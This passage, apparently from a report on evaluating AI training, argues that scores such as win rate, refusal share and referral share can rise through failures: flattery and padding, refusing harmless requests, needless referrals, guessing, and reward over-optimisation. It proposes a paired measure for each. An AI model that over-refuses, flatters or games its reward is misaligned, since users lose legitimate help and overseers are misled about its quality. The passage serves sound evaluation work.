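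The same answer can fail one test and pass another. An unconditional referral is likely an error for the mildly stressed new employee in Flathers' study, but emotional guidance without a referral could fail the overreliance criterion used by Ceron and colleagues. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria reflect particular values and that others might give more weight to users' autonomy. They also suggest that models meant purely as tools should have a failure rate of zero. A developer who used this criterion as a reward to reach zero would probably train a model to over-refer.

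### What a sound test would report together

Each score in the table can improve because of a failure, so a test of a training method needs a second measure that the same failure would make worse.

| Score | Failure that can improve it | Measure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in pairwise comparisons | Padding, formatting, flattery | Answer length, length-adjusted win rate, and accuracy on checkable questions |
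| Share of harmful requests refused | Refusing harmless requests | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Share of urgent cases referred | Needless referral | Referrals in cases that clinicians consider suitable for self-care |
| Share of questions answered correctly | Guessing | Shares answered wrongly and declined |
| Share of users' mistakes corrected | Contradicting users who are right | Agreement with users' true statements |
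| Reward from the training judge or program | Over-optimisation | Ratings from people or judges with no role in training |

Researchers should take all these measurements before and after training, on the same version of the model, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Repeating the training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Measuring several checkpoints would show whether a method is better or has merely moved the model further from its starting point.

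Evaluations should report the paired results separately, because their relative importance depends on how the model will be used. Suppose training raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 95% and refusals of similar-sounding harmless ones from 2% to 12%. If 1 in 100 of these requests is harmful, the new model refuses 5 more harmful requests and 990 more harmless ones out of every 10,000. That could be a good trade if the requests concern biological weapons but a bad one if they concern petty theft.
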